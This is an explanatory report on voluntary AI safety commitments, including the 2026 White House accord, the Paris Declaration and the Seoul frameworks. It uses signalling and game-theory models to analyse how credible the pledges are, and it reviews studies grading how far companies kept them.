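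The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that some of the steps repeated earlier promises or described what the companies were already doing. The external audit goes further in one respect than the 2023 commitments, in which the companies promised to have outside experts test their models. The accord's auditor examines the company's own controls, but an auditor who assesses only whether controls operate as intended could approve a weak one. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, objected more broadly in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

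The accord has no penalties and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", but the phrase adds little to the text, since any sincere promise creates a moral obligation. He also praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He told reporters that he would name someone to oversee the agreement, and suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise".

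The signatories said it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Amodei stressed that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished. Outside experts also disagreed. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord balanced regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including in safety. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

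### The deadlines of December and January

On 3 December 2026, the White House published dates that it had agreed with the six companies. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and "aim to hold" a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

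In early December none of these dates had passed, so it was too soon to say whether any company had complied. The roadmap will be the easiest promise to check, because the company has to announce it. A company can show that it has hired an auditor by naming the firm, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing any work. The board meeting is the weakest of the five promises, because a company that aimed to hold it in January and postponed it until June would still have kept this promise.

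### Pledges that include other bodies

Some pledges include both companies and organisations that do not sell AI. In February 2020, the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics with Microsoft, IBM, the UN Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian government. Its signatories endorse six principles, including transparency, inclusion and reliability. Leaders of several religions have since signed it. Very different institutions can agree on these values, but the principles describe few specific acts that an outsider could check.

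The Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026 is more specific. Its signatories were the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and the heads of Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had also signed the White House accord. Neither the US nor China signed the declaration.

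In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), available from the Dutch government, developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to set up ways to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. An inspector could test a shutdown mechanism by asking the company to use it. The promise to support independent evaluation is looser, because it applies "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and must be consistent with existing practices. A company that gives evaluators little access now could cite those practices to justify giving them no more.

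The wording also varies in strength. Developers "commit" to disclosure and shutdown mechanisms but only "acknowledge" the risk that people will remove a model's safeguards. That risk matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter and which several signatories release.

Governments committed to offer secure channels through which employees and others could report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. All the signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, which would make companies' results easier to compare. The declaration sets no deadline for these commitments.

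### Conditional offers to slow down

A company that fears losing to its rivals may still be willing to stop competing if they stop too, or if it approves of the rival that would win. OpenAI's 2018 charter contains a commitment of the second kind. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI commits to stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

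Suppose Anthropic had a 60 per cent chance of building AGI within two years. OpenAI could still decline to help by disputing that estimate or by judging that Anthropic was not careful enough. OpenAI's charter gives no one else the authority to decide that the condition has been met.

Other offers depend on everyone slowing down together. In January 2026, an interviewer at Davos asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it, and he said he thought so. Jakub Pachocki has proposed shared stopping points, which would turn such willingness into an agreement. Amodei has argued, in an essay and in public, for pacing frontier AI development, and Basu described him as the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down. After signing the September accord, however, Amodei said the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still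 under discussion".

The reason these offers depend on checking can be shown with some invented numbers. Suppose that Tarn AI and one rival must each choose whether to slow down or race, and that the outcomes are worth the following to Tarn:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Tarn slows down** | 10 | 0 |
| **Tarn races** | 7 | 4 |

Tarn's best outcome is that both companies slow down, and its worst is that it slows down alone. Let *p* be the probability that the rival keeps its word. Slowing down is worth 10*p* to Tarn on average, and racing is worth 7*p* + 4(1 − *p*). Slowing down is therefore better only if *p* is above 4/7, or about 57 per cent. If Tarn thinks the probability is lower than that, it will race, even though it sincerely wants both companies to slow down.

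Now suppose inspectors would catch a cheating rival nine times out of ten, early enough for Tarn to start racing again and get 4 instead of 0. Slowing down becomes the better choice once *p* is above about 12 per cent. Inspections let Tarn slow down without trusting its rival much, because they reduce what Tarn loses if the rival cheats.

Tarn may also be tempted to cheat. If racing while its rival slowed down were worth 12 instead of 7, Tarn would race even if it fully trusted the rival. Inspections of Tarn could remove the temptation. If inspectors caught Tarn cheating nine times out of ten and the rival then resumed racing, cheating would be worth an average of 4.8, compared with 10 for keeping the agreement. Each company therefore has to be able to inspect the other and be open to inspection itself.

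AI developers face more than one rival and cannot see much of what they would need to check. Model releases are public, but a company can train a model and use it internally for months without telling anybody. An offer to slow down "if others do" also has to specify who the others are, since a pause by American companies might not satisfy a developer worried about Chinese ones. Competition law may also be an obstacle, because agreements between rivals to restrict output can be illegal.

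A company that offers to slow down if its rivals do can always claim that they have not, as long as it has no way to check. An executive who expects rivals to keep racing can make the offer without expecting to have to slow down, and outsiders cannot tell from the offer alone whether it is sincere.

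## Why a declaration alone is weak evidence

A promise to stop at a dangerous threshold is good evidence only if developers that would stop are much more likely to make it than developers that would not. Signing most AI pledges has almost no downside and brings good publicity for both kinds of developer, so a signature is weak evidence of which kind signed.

### How far a signature should move an estimate

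Suppose that 30 per cent of AI developers are sincere, meaning that they would stop training a model if it reached a danger threshold. Some of the others may be lying about their plans, while others honestly expect to stop but are wrong about themselves. A government asks every developer to sign a pledge to stop, and 95 per cent of the sincere ones sign. So do 85 per cent of the rest, because refusing would look bad and the threshold seems far away.

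Suppose that 300 of 1,000 developers are sincere, and that 285 of those sign, along with 595 of the other 700. Of the 880 signatories, 285, or about 32 per cent, are sincere. A signature should therefore raise someone's estimate of the chance that a developer would stop from 30 per cent to about 32 per cent.

This calculation is an application of Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

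The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Here it is 95/85, or about 1.12. Multiplying the starting odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43, by this ratio gives 0.48, which is again a probability of about 32 per cent.

Suppose developers can also do something that requires a sacrifice or that others can check, such as giving an outside body the power to block a release. If 80 per cent of sincere developers do this and 10 per cent of the rest do, the likelihood ratio is 8, and the probability that a developer who does it is sincere rises to about 77 per cent.

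| What a developer does | Sincere developers who do it | Others who do it | Likelihood ratio | Probability that it is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs the pledge | 95% | 85% | 1.12 | 32% |
| Refuses to sign | 5% | 15% | 0.33 | 13% |
| Does the costly act | 80% | 10% | 8 | 77% |
| Does not do the costly act | 20% | 90% | 0.22 | 9% |

With these numbers, a refusal to sign is much stronger evidence than a signature. Real refusals are harder to interpret, because a careful company may decline to promise something it is not sure it can do. The absence of Microsoft and Amazon from the September 2026 accord, for example, could have several explanations.

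Signing many pledges is not much stronger evidence than signing one. If each signature were independent evidence, ten would raise the probability from 30 to about 57 per cent. But a developer that signs one pledge for the publicity will probably sign the next for the same reason. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all signed the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and the September 2026 accord, so the third signature added little to what outsiders could learn from the first.

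All these percentages are invented. Nobody has measured the real ones, though companies' records of keeping past commitments give some guide to them. People may also disagree about the starting figure of 30 per cent, but an optimist who starts at 60 per cent should still move only to 63 per cent on seeing a signature.

### When cheap talk is believable

Cheap talk is a message that requires no sacrifice from its sender and does not bind the sender to anything. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues that such messages are sometimes useful. In its example, a company called Rayco must give a new employee, Sally, either a demanding job or an easy one without knowing her ability. If Sally would be bored in a job below her ability and stressed in one above it, she has no reason to lie, and Rayco can ask her. If the demanding job pays better and Rayco cannot monitor her work, Sally will claim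 high ability whether or not she has it, so Rayco learns nothing from asking.

A developer that tells a regulator it is careful is in a similar position to Sally when she wants the better-paid job, because it would like lighter rules whether or not it is careful.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that vague statements can sometimes be informative where exact ones cannot. Suppose developers are spread evenly from 0 to 100 on a scale of caution, and each wants the public to think it 10 points more cautious than it is. The public could not rely on exact scores, because every developer would inflate its own. But the public could still learn something from two broad statements, "we are careful" and "we make no special claims".

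Suppose the public takes the modest statement to mean a score below 30, and so guesses 15, and takes the stronger statement to mean a score above 30, and so guesses 65. A developer with a score of 20 wants the public to guess 30, so it makes the modest statement, because 15 is closer to 30 than 65 is. A developer with a score of 40 wants a guess of 50, so it makes the stronger statement. Both have told the truth. But if every developer wanted to seem 25 points more cautious than it was, they would all say "we are careful" and the public would learn nothing.

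AI companies are probably closer to that second case, because looking more careful rarely hurts them. When it does hurt them, their talk is more informative. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, studied millions of online bargaining interactions. Items that sellers listed at multiples of $100 received offers 8 to 12 per cent lower than other items but were 15 to 25 per cent more likely to sell. Typing a round number is free, but buyers take it as a sign that the seller is in a hurry. Patient sellers avoid round numbers because they do not want the lower offers.

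In the same way, a company that announced it would always release models six months after its rivals could lose investors and customers who believed it. A careless company would therefore hesitate to make the announcement. General statements of concern about safety carry less of this risk and may even be good for business. An analysis published by Fudan University described how observers linked Anthropic's 2026 call for an industry-wide slowdown to its plans to go public. They may be wrong about Anthropic's motives, but if such a call can raise a company's valuation, an insincere company also has a reason to make one.

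Promises have a further weakness, because the speaker can change course after the listener has acted on them. Farrell and Rabin proposed two tests. A message is "self-signaling" if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is "self-committing" if the speaker, once believed, has an incentive to carry it out.

The invented example of Tarn AI and its rival shows how a promise can pass one test but fail the other. Tarn gets 10 if both companies slow down, 7 if it races while its rival slows down, and 4 if both race. Suppose Tarn announces that it will slow down. If the rival believes this and slows down too, Tarn does better by keeping its word, so the promise is self-committing. But the promise is not self-signaling, because even if Tarn secretly planned to race, it would want the rival to believe the promise and slow down, which would give Tarn 7 instead of 4.

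The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that a listener has no reason to believe a promise that the speaker would want believed whether or not they meant to keep it. Farrell and Rabin saw the force of this argument but suspected that talking would still help the two sides cooperate. They discussed a similar case in which a firm tells its competitor, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." The firm would like its rival to cut output even if it did not intend to cut its own. Yet competition law discourages such conversations on the suspicion that they can help firms cooperate, and experiments generally support that suspicion.

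If racing alone were worth 12 to Tarn, it would be tempted to cheat, and its promise would fail both tests. Two companies that cared only about these payoffs could not avoid such a race just by talking.

### What separates the sincere from the rest

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) models when an act can reveal what words cannot. Employers in the model cannot see how productive an applicant is. Some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2. Education does not make anyone more productive, but less productive workers find it harder. An amount of education *y* requires *y* in money and effort from them, but only *y*/2 from more productive workers.

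Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least an amount *y\** of education, and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker will skip education if 1 is more than 2 − *y\**, so *y\** must be above 1. A more productive worker will get the education if 2 − *y\**/2 is more than 1, so *y\** must be below 2. With any requirement between 1 and 2, employers can tell the two groups apart perfectly.

By the same reasoning, an AI commitment is credible only if the benefit of being believed is greater than what a sincere developer loses by making it, but smaller than what an insincere one would lose.

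Suppose a reputation for care would bring Tarn, an AI developer, $100 million in contracts, and Tarn can earn it by letting inspectors delay any release. This would cost a sincere Tarn $60 million, because it planned to do most of the safety work anyway. It would cost an insincere Tarn $150 million, because the inspectors would delay models it meant to rush out. Only a sincere Tarn would let the inspectors in. If Tarn could earn the same reputation by giving $60 million to a safety charity, it would donate whether or not it was sincere. An expensive act is therefore weak evidence of sincerity if it costs everyone the same and everyone gains the same from it.

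Spence also noted that a signal may be informative about whether someone suits one job and not another. A developer that spends heavily to prevent theft of its models probably values its trade secrets, but the spending is much weaker evidence that it would withhold a dangerous model.

In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) applied signalling theory to how AI developers convey that their work benefits society. Rosenstock argued that explicit statements of ethical commitment cannot signal ethical intent on their own, because to do so they would have to reliably accompany ethical behaviour. Outsiders can also learn from acts that a company never meant as signals. Signals can mislead unintentionally, so people can doubt a company's pledge without accusing the company of lying.

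Rosenstock also pointed out that developers can send some signals without changing what they do, but may be unable to make larger sacrifices and still compete. Suppose that only 30 per cent of sincere developers could make a certain sacrifice and did so, along with 3 per cent of insincere ones. Making it would still be strong evidence, raising the probability of sincerity from 30 to about 81 per cent. Not making it would lower the probability only to about 24 per cent, since most sincere developers would not have made it either. In a highly competitive industry, outsiders should therefore be slow to condemn a company for not making a large sacrifice.

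### Four kinds of costly signal

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) sorted costly signals into four kinds by whether the sender bears the cost now or later, and whether the cost depends on what the sender then does. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, applied the four kinds to AI.

| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Effect of keeping the promise | AI example from CSET |
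|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | The sender avoids the cost | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | Now | None | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Later | None | Sustained verification of AI systems, or accounting for the chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | Now | The sender recovers some of the cost | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

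Some of these examples are weaker than they look. A public promise to test models constrains a company only if people would notice that it had skipped the tests and it would then lose customers or be fined. Interpretable models may save a developer money later by making faults easier to find, but the developer would get much of that saving even if it broke its safety promises.

Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similar product, and CSET's report classed the revenue Anthropic gave up as an instalment cost. According to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said the decision had a clear business cost because the company lost the lead in consumer AI.

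The delay is better evidence than a pledge, but Anthropic lost more by waiting than it knowingly gave up, because few people foresaw how popular ChatGPT would be. A less careful company might also have waited if its product was unfinished or it had too few chips to serve the public.

Anthropic made a similar choice in April 2026, when it published a report on Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, and announced that it would not release the model generally because of its skill at cyberattacks. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* says Anthropic instead gave access to selected technology partners, so that defenders could prepare before others had equally capable models. Anthropic gave up sales to the general public but gained publicity for the model's abilities and closer ties with important customers, which an insincere developer would value too. To judge how strong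 a signal this was, outsiders would need to know how much revenue Anthropic lost, net of those gains.

Quek tested whether people find costly signals more credible, using 1,707 American adults whom he recruited online in December 2017. Each participant read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a piece of territory. Quek varied the kind of cost attached to the threat and its size, which was 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). These were the average ratings:

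| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Instalment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A high sunk cost or a high reducible cost made the threat clearly more credible than a free one. Tying hands had a smaller effect (p = 0.035). For instalment costs, the difference between a free threat and a costly one could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.147). A low cost made the threat more credible only if X could recover it by carrying out the threat. If the same is true of AI, a company gains little credibility from a low-cost commitment unless it can recover the cost by keeping its word.

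The ratings for free threats also varied widely, from 3.11 to 4.45, even though X bore no cost in any of them. A free threat described in the language of tying hands scored higher than a threat with a high sunk cost. Both the wording and the cost evidently affected the ratings, so the results are more reliable for comparing sizes of cost than for ranking the four kinds.

The participants were judging an imaginary country's threat to fight, whereas an AI safety commitment is usually a promise to hold back. The experiments also measured people's beliefs, which can be wrong. In the sunk-cost experiment, 54 per cent of those who read about a free threat found it credible. Companies may therefore gain trust from free declarations even when these are poor evidence.

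### When the insincere gain most from being believed

Promises of restraint can be harder to signal credibly than threats. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States might convince rival countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Rivals that did not believe this might attack first.

Both a restrained United States and an aggressive one would want to prevent such an attack, but the aggressive one would gain more because it would also get the chance to dominate its rivals later. If avoiding an attack is worth 100 to a restrained country and 500 to an aggressive one, the aggressive country would accept any sunk cost that the restrained one would, and rivals could not tell them apart. Instalment costs have the same weakness, since both countries incur them whatever they do later.

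A similar problem could arise with companies. A careful developer that persuades regulators to leave it alone saves some paperwork, but a reckless one may also get to release a dangerous model before its rivals. If that makes being trusted far more valuable to the reckless developer, it may be willing to spend more on appearing careful.

Tying hands and reducible costs are more likely to work, because they increase what the promiser loses by breaking the promise. Patell and Guest discussed escrow, in which a country hands valuable assets to a third party and loses them if it breaks its word. It could, for instance, keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, knowing that the host could seize them.

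A company such as Tarn could similarly place $2 billion in escrow and forfeit it if it released a model without the promised tests. This would strongly deter Tarn while an early release was worth $1 billion, but not if it built a model worth $10 billion. Patell and Guest call this the "power shift problem": a penalty that seems enormous now may be trivial to someone who has gained powerful AI. The threat of a damaged reputation may weaken in the same way if whoever gains powerful AI no longer depends on the people they have let down.

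Intentions can also change, which Patell and Guest call the "type shift problem". A country may make a sincere promise and then get new leaders, or its leaders may change their minds once they have overwhelming power. Companies change leaders too. Demis Hassabis is no longer chief executive of Google DeepMind, so evidence of his personal caution is now a weaker guide to what the company will do.

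The surest solution would be to make a breach impossible, for example by building AI systems that could not help with an attack. But developers do not know how to make AI systems refuse reliably, and rivals would also need to confirm that no secret system existed. Patell and Guest were more optimistic about cases where rivals are unsure whether the United States will gain decisive power or would abuse it. In those cases, several imperfect signals together might reassure rivals enough to prevent a war.

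A developer that would keep its word may gain nothing from being reliable if outsiders cannot see that it is. *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* (Li, 2026) models a borrower who offers an investor an interest rate. After the investor invests, the borrower either repays the money with interest or defaults, in which case a court gives the investor the borrower's other assets. A borrower with more assets has more to lose by defaulting and can credibly offer a higher rate, which attracts a larger investment.

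In one version of the model, a borrower known to have assets of 0.75 can offer 50 per cent interest, while one known to have about 0.31 can offer only 25 per cent. If the investor cannot see the assets, the poorer borrower is tempted to offer 50 per cent too, take the larger investment and default. Li showed that under a standard assumption about how investors interpret unexpected offers, both borrowers end up offering 25 per cent, and the richer borrower does no better than the poorer one.

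Disclosure therefore helps in Li's model only if it rules out the worst possibility. A credit rating does this by placing borrowers in bands, and each borrower gets the terms that suit the weakest member of its band. By analogy, a safety certificate would help a careful developer only if the most careless developers could not obtain it. However, the borrower and investor in Li's model deal with each other only once, and earlier models of long-running relationships gave the opposite result about hidden reliability. AI companies deal repeatedly with the same governments and large customers, so a careful company may have time to show that it is reliable.

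### What bare declarations can still achieve

A statement is most informative when the speaker would suffer if the listener were misled. A developer that discovers a flaw in widely used security software has good reason to warn its rivals accurately, because an attack through that software could damage confidence in the whole industry. It has less reason to be truthful about when its next model will be ready, because a rival could use that information to overtake it.

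Talk can also help companies that want to coordinate but disagree about the details. *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) examines firms considering entry into an industry with room for only one of them. Each wants to enter, but only if the others stay out. Announcements helped the firms avoid entering together, but could not coordinate them completely if their interests conflicted even slightly. Farrell suggested that the same analysis applies to choosing compatibility standards. AI developers might use public statements to settle on a common safety test, even though each would prefer the test on which its own models did best. They would find it harder to agree this way on who should slow down.

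Reputation can discourage lying even when a declaration has no formal penalty. Spence's job applicants enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, whereas large AI companies make public promises year after year. Suppose public trust is worth $50 million a year to Tarn, which values each year's income at 90 per cent of the previous year's. All future years of trust, starting with the next, are worth $450 million today. If breaking a promise would bring in $300 million but would certainly destroy that trust, Tarn should keep the promise. If the public had only a 50 per cent chance of finding out, the expected loss would be $225 million, and Tarn would profit from breaking the promise. Reputation therefore works best when outsiders can check the promise and the company expects to need trust for a long time. A company that thinks the next two years will decide the race has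 less reason to protect its reputation.

Speakers who want to seem better than they are may exaggerate even if they dislike lying or fear its consequences. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009), the economist Navin Kartik modelled such speakers. They inflate their claims, and listeners learn to discount them. Listeners can still distinguish the weaker speakers from one another, but the strongest all make the highest claim available, so listeners can't tell them apart. By contrast, in models where speakers can withhold evidence but cannot falsify it, listeners become suspicious of silence. If the developer with the best test results publishes them, the next best has a reason to publish too, so that nobody mistakes it for one of the worst.

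A public declaration also creates common knowledge. Everyone knows what the company promised and knows that others know it, which can help employees object. Alex Turner could confront senior colleagues at Google with the 2018 weapons pledge because their signatures were public. But staff do not always push a company towards its commitments. After OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, Microsoft and OpenAI's own employees got him reinstated. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey in the *Harvard Law Review*, saw this as a sign that OpenAI might already have drifted substantially from its original commitments.

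Finally, many people keep promises that nobody can enforce. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) tested this in *Promises and Partnership* with a two-player game. If A opted out, each player received $5. If A opted in, B could either keep $14 and leave A with nothing, or accept $10 and roll a die that gave A $12 with probability five in six. If A received nothing, A could not tell whether B had kept the $14 or had rolled and lost. A purely selfish B would never roll, and if A expected this, A would opt out.

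In some sessions, B could first send A a written message. The share of B players who chose to roll rose from 44 per cent without messages to 67 per cent with them, and the share of A players who opted in rose from 56 to 74 per cent. Charness and Dufwenberg's explanation was that people who make a promise believe the other person is counting on them, and would feel guilty about letting that person down. A later experiment had similar results even when the experimenters could not tell who had made which choice, so the players were probably not just trying to impress the researchers.

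Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises*, tested a different explanation, that people care about keeping their own word. Pairs of players exchanged messages, and Vanberg then gave some of them new partners. Only the player making the decision knew about the switch, and that player could see whether the new partner had received a promise from someone else. The new partner still expected any such promise to be kept. Roughly three-quarters of players kept a promise they had made themselves, but only slightly more than half acted generously towards someone who was relying on another person's promise. Players evidently felt more bound by their own word than by the other person's expectations.

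The experiments give some reason to take promises by individuals seriously, especially when the same person will later decide whether to keep them. They give less reason to trust promises by companies. The chief executive who signs a pledge may have left before the company has to act on it, and Vanberg's results suggest that a successor would feel less bound by it. B gave up only $4 by rolling the die, whereas an AI company might have to give up billions of dollars and its lead over rivals to keep its pledge.

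The form of the promise matters too. Charness and Dufwenberg later replaced free-form messages with a ready-made promise that B could either send or withhold, and this promise did much less to encourage cooperation. Joint AI pledges resemble the ready-made promise, since most signatories sign a text someone else drafted.

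## How far companies have kept their commitments

Researchers and campaigners have graded AI companies against the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and an accord on elections. The companies published evidence for about half of what they promised the White House. Six of the 16 original Seoul signatories fully met their deadline for publishing a safety framework. The grades mostly measure what companies have disclosed, so a company may have done either more or less than its grade suggests.

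### The White House commitments

In the most detailed study, Wang and colleagues applied their 30 yes-or-no indicators to what 16 companies had published by 31 December 2024. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analyses, so each company controlled the evidence about itself.

The researchers collected each company's main documents, such as technical reports, safety policies and blog posts. They then used a script to ask the AI search engine Perplexity what the company had done under each indicator since the start of 2023, and read the pages it found. Two of the four researchers independently scored every indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each score. When they disagreed, all four discussed the case and settled on a final score.

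One indicator concerns theft by employees. As part of protecting model weights, the companies promised to establish "a robust insider threat detection program". Anthropic scored one because it mentioned an insider risk programme in its safety framework. Nvidia offers related services to its clients but had not clearly disclosed using such a programme itself, so it scored zero. Microsoft also scored zero because it did not describe such a programme for its Phi models or AI services.

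Microsoft's zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence of a programme to catch thieves among its staff. It may still have had one, because companies have security reasons for not explaining how they monitor employees. Anthropic scored one because it said it had a programme, but the score doesn't show that the programme would catch a thief.

The average score was 53 per cent, although abstracts of different versions give figures from 52 to 54. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77), Microsoft (73), and Amazon and Meta (67 each). Apple came last with 13 per cent, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off date. Scores also varied widely between commitments:

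| Commitment | Average score | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and similar tools | 92% | Companies that made no audio or image models received full marks |
| Public reports on models | 64% | All 16 described what their models could do, but only five earned the point for safety evaluations |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
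| Sharing information about risks | 53% | All 16 had joined a suitable forum, but only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that they shared information with the government |
| Testing before release | 35% | Only Anthropic and OpenAI covered every risk listed in the text |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Bounties for reporting flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
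| Protecting model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

The score for watermarks is misleadingly high. Eight of the 16 companies made no models that produce sound or images, so each automatically received all four points. Without those points, the average across all the commitments would fall from 53 to 50 per cent.

The researchers give Palantir two different scores for protecting weights. Their text lists it among the eleven companies with zero, but their table of individual scores shows full marks. Full marks for Palantir would raise the average from 17 to 23 per cent, still the lowest of the eight.

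The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76 per cent, but two people assigning ones and zeros at random in roughly the same proportions would agree about half the time. Wang and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments. For example, they gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, but another scorer could reasonably have given it a zero because encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

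The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association concerned with the safety of advanced AI. They averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other ten companies. Membership helped them earn two points for sharing information, but without those two indicators the averages would still be 73 and 42 per cent.

Companies that signed in July 2023 also scored higher on average than those that signed that September, by 69 per cent to 45. But six of the seven July signatories are the forum's members, and the seventh, Inflection, scored only 37 per cent. Signing early therefore probably matters less than something the forum's members have in common, such as the money and staff to document what they do.

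### What the companies say they did

In 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven companies that first signed the White House commitments what they had done to keep them, and all but Inflection replied. Heikkilä found evidence of more testing, watermarking and safety research, but less evidence of progress in sharing information or reporting publicly.

Amazon and Google later described their progress in emails published by the Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute at New York University. Amazon wrote in January 2025 that it had worked with other companies on ways to test its models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Wang and colleagues had given Amazon a zero for testing by outsiders, saying they had found no relevant evidence. Under another indicator, however, they noted that Amazon had reported external testing of its Nova models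 without giving the results. They may have had a reason for not counting this testing, but they did not give one, so Amazon could fairly dispute the zero.

Google went through the White House commitments one by one. On protecting model weights, it wrote that it develops and stores its models on its own infrastructure, where it "can apply" its security framework. Readers cannot tell from this how many employees can access the weights. Google cited its signature on the Seoul commitments as evidence that it was sharing information about risks, and the election accord as evidence on watermarking. Both are further promises, so they are weak evidence that Google kept the earlier ones.

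Wang and colleagues rejected some of the companies' claims. Salesforce claimed credit for encouraging outsiders to report flaws because it ran a bounty scheme, but it had not said that the scheme covered its AI systems. Meta claimed to have shared information with governments and other companies by publishing material about its models. The researchers counted this as public reporting and gave points for information sharing only when a company shared something it had not already made public.

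### The Seoul safety frameworks

The Seoul commitments are easier to grade in one respect, because they set a deadline for publishing a document. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the 16 original signatories after the deadline passed on 10 February 2025. It found that ten had not publicly fulfilled the promise in full. Six received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies, divided the same results into six companies that had fully met the commitments, four that had partly met them and six that had fallen short.

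The six that fell short were probably those with no framework. In early 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed frameworks from ten of the 16 companies. It listed none from IBM, Inflection, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu AI.

Whether the other ten kept their commitments is less clear. The Midas Project judged that even the frameworks of OpenAI and Microsoft had vague thresholds. Meta promised protection against theft only as far as was "commercially practicable", and Google's adoption of some measures could depend on whether other developers adopted them too. A strict grader might conclude that such conditions defeat the purpose of the promise, but a lenient one might consider it kept because each company published a framework as promised. The tracker's creator described the grades as one opinionated view and advised readers not to take them too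 seriously.

By June 2026, more than a year after the deadline, at least two of the 16 original signatories, Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), still had not published a framework. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covered seven of the 16, also found that Anthropic and Meta had substantially implemented theirs, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were still doing so. For Anthropic, at least, this finding came from the company's own survey answer.

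### The 2024 election accord

In February 2024, 27 technology companies signed an accord in Munich on deceptive AI content in elections. Their eight commitments included detecting such content, being open about their policies and helping to educate the public. The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) examined what the companies reported over the following year.

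The companies had three main chances to report. About 85 per cent gave some information to Senator Mark Warner, who wrote to them in May 2024. Fewer than half contributed to the progress updates on the accord's website, which covered the period to September, and 12 of the 27 answered a request from the Brennan Center in December. ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok responded all three times.

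Across the three rounds, companies addressed an average of 66 per cent of the eight commitments. This figure measures how often companies wrote something about a commitment, not how often they kept it. The Brennan Center accepted what they wrote without checking it.

The researchers then rated each answer as evidence that the company had met the commitment, evidence that it had partly met it, or no evidence of either. According to the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), about two-thirds of the lowest ratings went to companies that had not submitted a report. The rest went to companies whose reports left out the commitment being rated. Anthropic, for instance, told Warner about seven of its commitments but not about its commitment to educate the public, so it received the lowest rating for that one.

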